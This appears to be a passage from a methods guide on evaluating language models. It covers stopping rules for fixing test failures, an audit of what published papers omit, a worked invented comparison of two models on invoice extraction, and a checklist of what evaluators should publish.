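A set of guidelines for testing autonomous agents gives the most concrete stopping rule, which sorts failures into three kinds. A spurious failure, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may hurt performance on others, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

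Under these guidelines, evaluators work on a development set until they have dealt with all spurious failures and tackled every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, tackling the five most important is enough. Then they move to the test set, where they may still fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes, but must leave real failures as they are. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They don't have to show that none exists, since another team might find one after a hundred attempts.

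The guidelines describe these recommendations as informed guesses, and the procedure as a whole was untested. The distinction between spurious and real failures is still useful for invoices. A code fence around correct JSON is a spurious failure, and the evaluator should repair it wherever it appears. A due date copied from the wrong line is a real failure if it persists despite clear definitions and examples. Repairing failures after seeing the test results gives the evaluator some freedom to favour a model, so the evaluator should apply the same repairs to every model and also report the unrepaired score.

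### What published papers leave out

Readers can judge the effort behind a result only if the paper describes it, and few papers do so fully. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to read the papers and could get the full text of 4,766.

| Information | Share of applicable full texts that state it (%) |
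|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning mode was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18 |

The last row covers 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. The figure for prompting strategy is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper can include the fact that the model got no worked examples and still leave out the prompt itself. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, in which 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt.

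An unreported setting doesn't make a result wrong. The researchers may have tested the model well and described the test badly, and the audit didn't rerun any experiments. But a reader who doesn't know whether reasoning was on can't tell how close a low score is to the model's limit. Small losses also add up. If nine settings each kept 95% of a model's performance and their effects multiplied, 63% would remain.

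In their audit of papers, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The audit found no clear difference in model strength between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones.

### One decision from start to finish

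In this invented example, a firm wants to pay invoices automatically and is choosing between models A and B. The firm has 1,000 invoices with known answers, each from a different supplier. A model gets an invoice right only if it gets every field right, including any that should be blank.

The evaluator first writes a prompt with the field definitions, fixes the scoring rule and sets aside 400 randomly chosen invoices for the final test. That is more than the Network's rule of thumb suggests, but the firm needs to detect differences of a few points. The evaluator uses five of the other invoices for trying things out and the remaining 595 for tuning.

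The evaluator then tests twelve prompt variants on the tuning set for each of the two models, reads the errors after each round, tries to correct the most common kind and keeps the variant with the highest score. This takes 12 × 2 × 595 = 14,280 calls.

On the tuning set, most of B's errors are blank due dates on invoices that give payment terms, such as "within 21 days", instead of a date. The answer key contains the calculated date. The original prompt doesn't mention payment terms, and A happens to calculate the date anyway, while B doesn't. B's best prompt variant tells it to calculate the date. This change is legitimate because it defines the field without giving away any answers.

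The evaluator now freezes both tuned prompts and runs each model on the 400 held-out invoices, once with the fixed prompt and once with its own. These are the results:

| Prompt | Model A right | Model B right | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 328 (82.0%) | 300 (75.0%) | 52 | 24 |
| Tuned | 336 (84.0%) | 352 (88.0%) | 18 | 34 |

With the fixed prompt, A leads by 7 points (95% interval about 3 to 11), and the McNemar statistic is 28² / 76, or 10.3. With tuned prompts, B leads by 4 points (95% interval about 0.5 to 7.5), and the statistic is 16² / 52, or 4.9.

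Each result supports a different claim. The fixed-prompt result shows that A does better for someone who uses that prompt unchanged. It doesn't show that A reads invoices better, because much of A's lead came from guessing an unstated convention. If the evaluator had noticed the gap in time, they could have added the missing definition to the fixed prompt for both models.

After this amount of tuning, B probably does better than A, with a score of 88% against 84%. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for A's earlier lead, and a longer search might help A more than B. B's score also shows that it can handle most invoices of this kind (95% interval 84% to 91%), so its earlier score of 75% underestimated its ability. Neither model's tuned score is an upper limit on what it can do.

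The firm should choose B if A and B cost about the same and it is willing to maintain a prompt for B. If it wants to keep its existing prompt, A is the better choice. Before paying anything automatically, it should check how many of the errors are invented values and how many are blanks.

If a regulator asked whether model A is unable to process 95% of such invoices correctly, a tester could say only that it didn't reach 95% with any of the twelve prompt variants. A firmer answer would require testing the model with more varied prompts, a reasoning mode, tools and perhaps fine-tuning, and checking that the answer key is right.

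### What to publish

A reader should be able to rerun the test and see how the evaluator chose the prompt. For an extraction test, that takes:

- the full text of every message, including worked examples and any default text that the chat template adds
- the placement and order of the instructions, examples, document and question, and the number of copies of each
- the exact model version, the provider and the date of the test
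- the temperature, reasoning setting, output limit, number of runs and any tools
- the scoring code, the answer key's conventions, the parse rate and any repairs to replies
- every prompt variant tried on each model, including those that did worse, with the reason for each change
- the spread of scores across the variants, with the number of variants and items
- the rule for choosing the reported prompt, when the evaluator set it, and which items served for tuning and which for the final score
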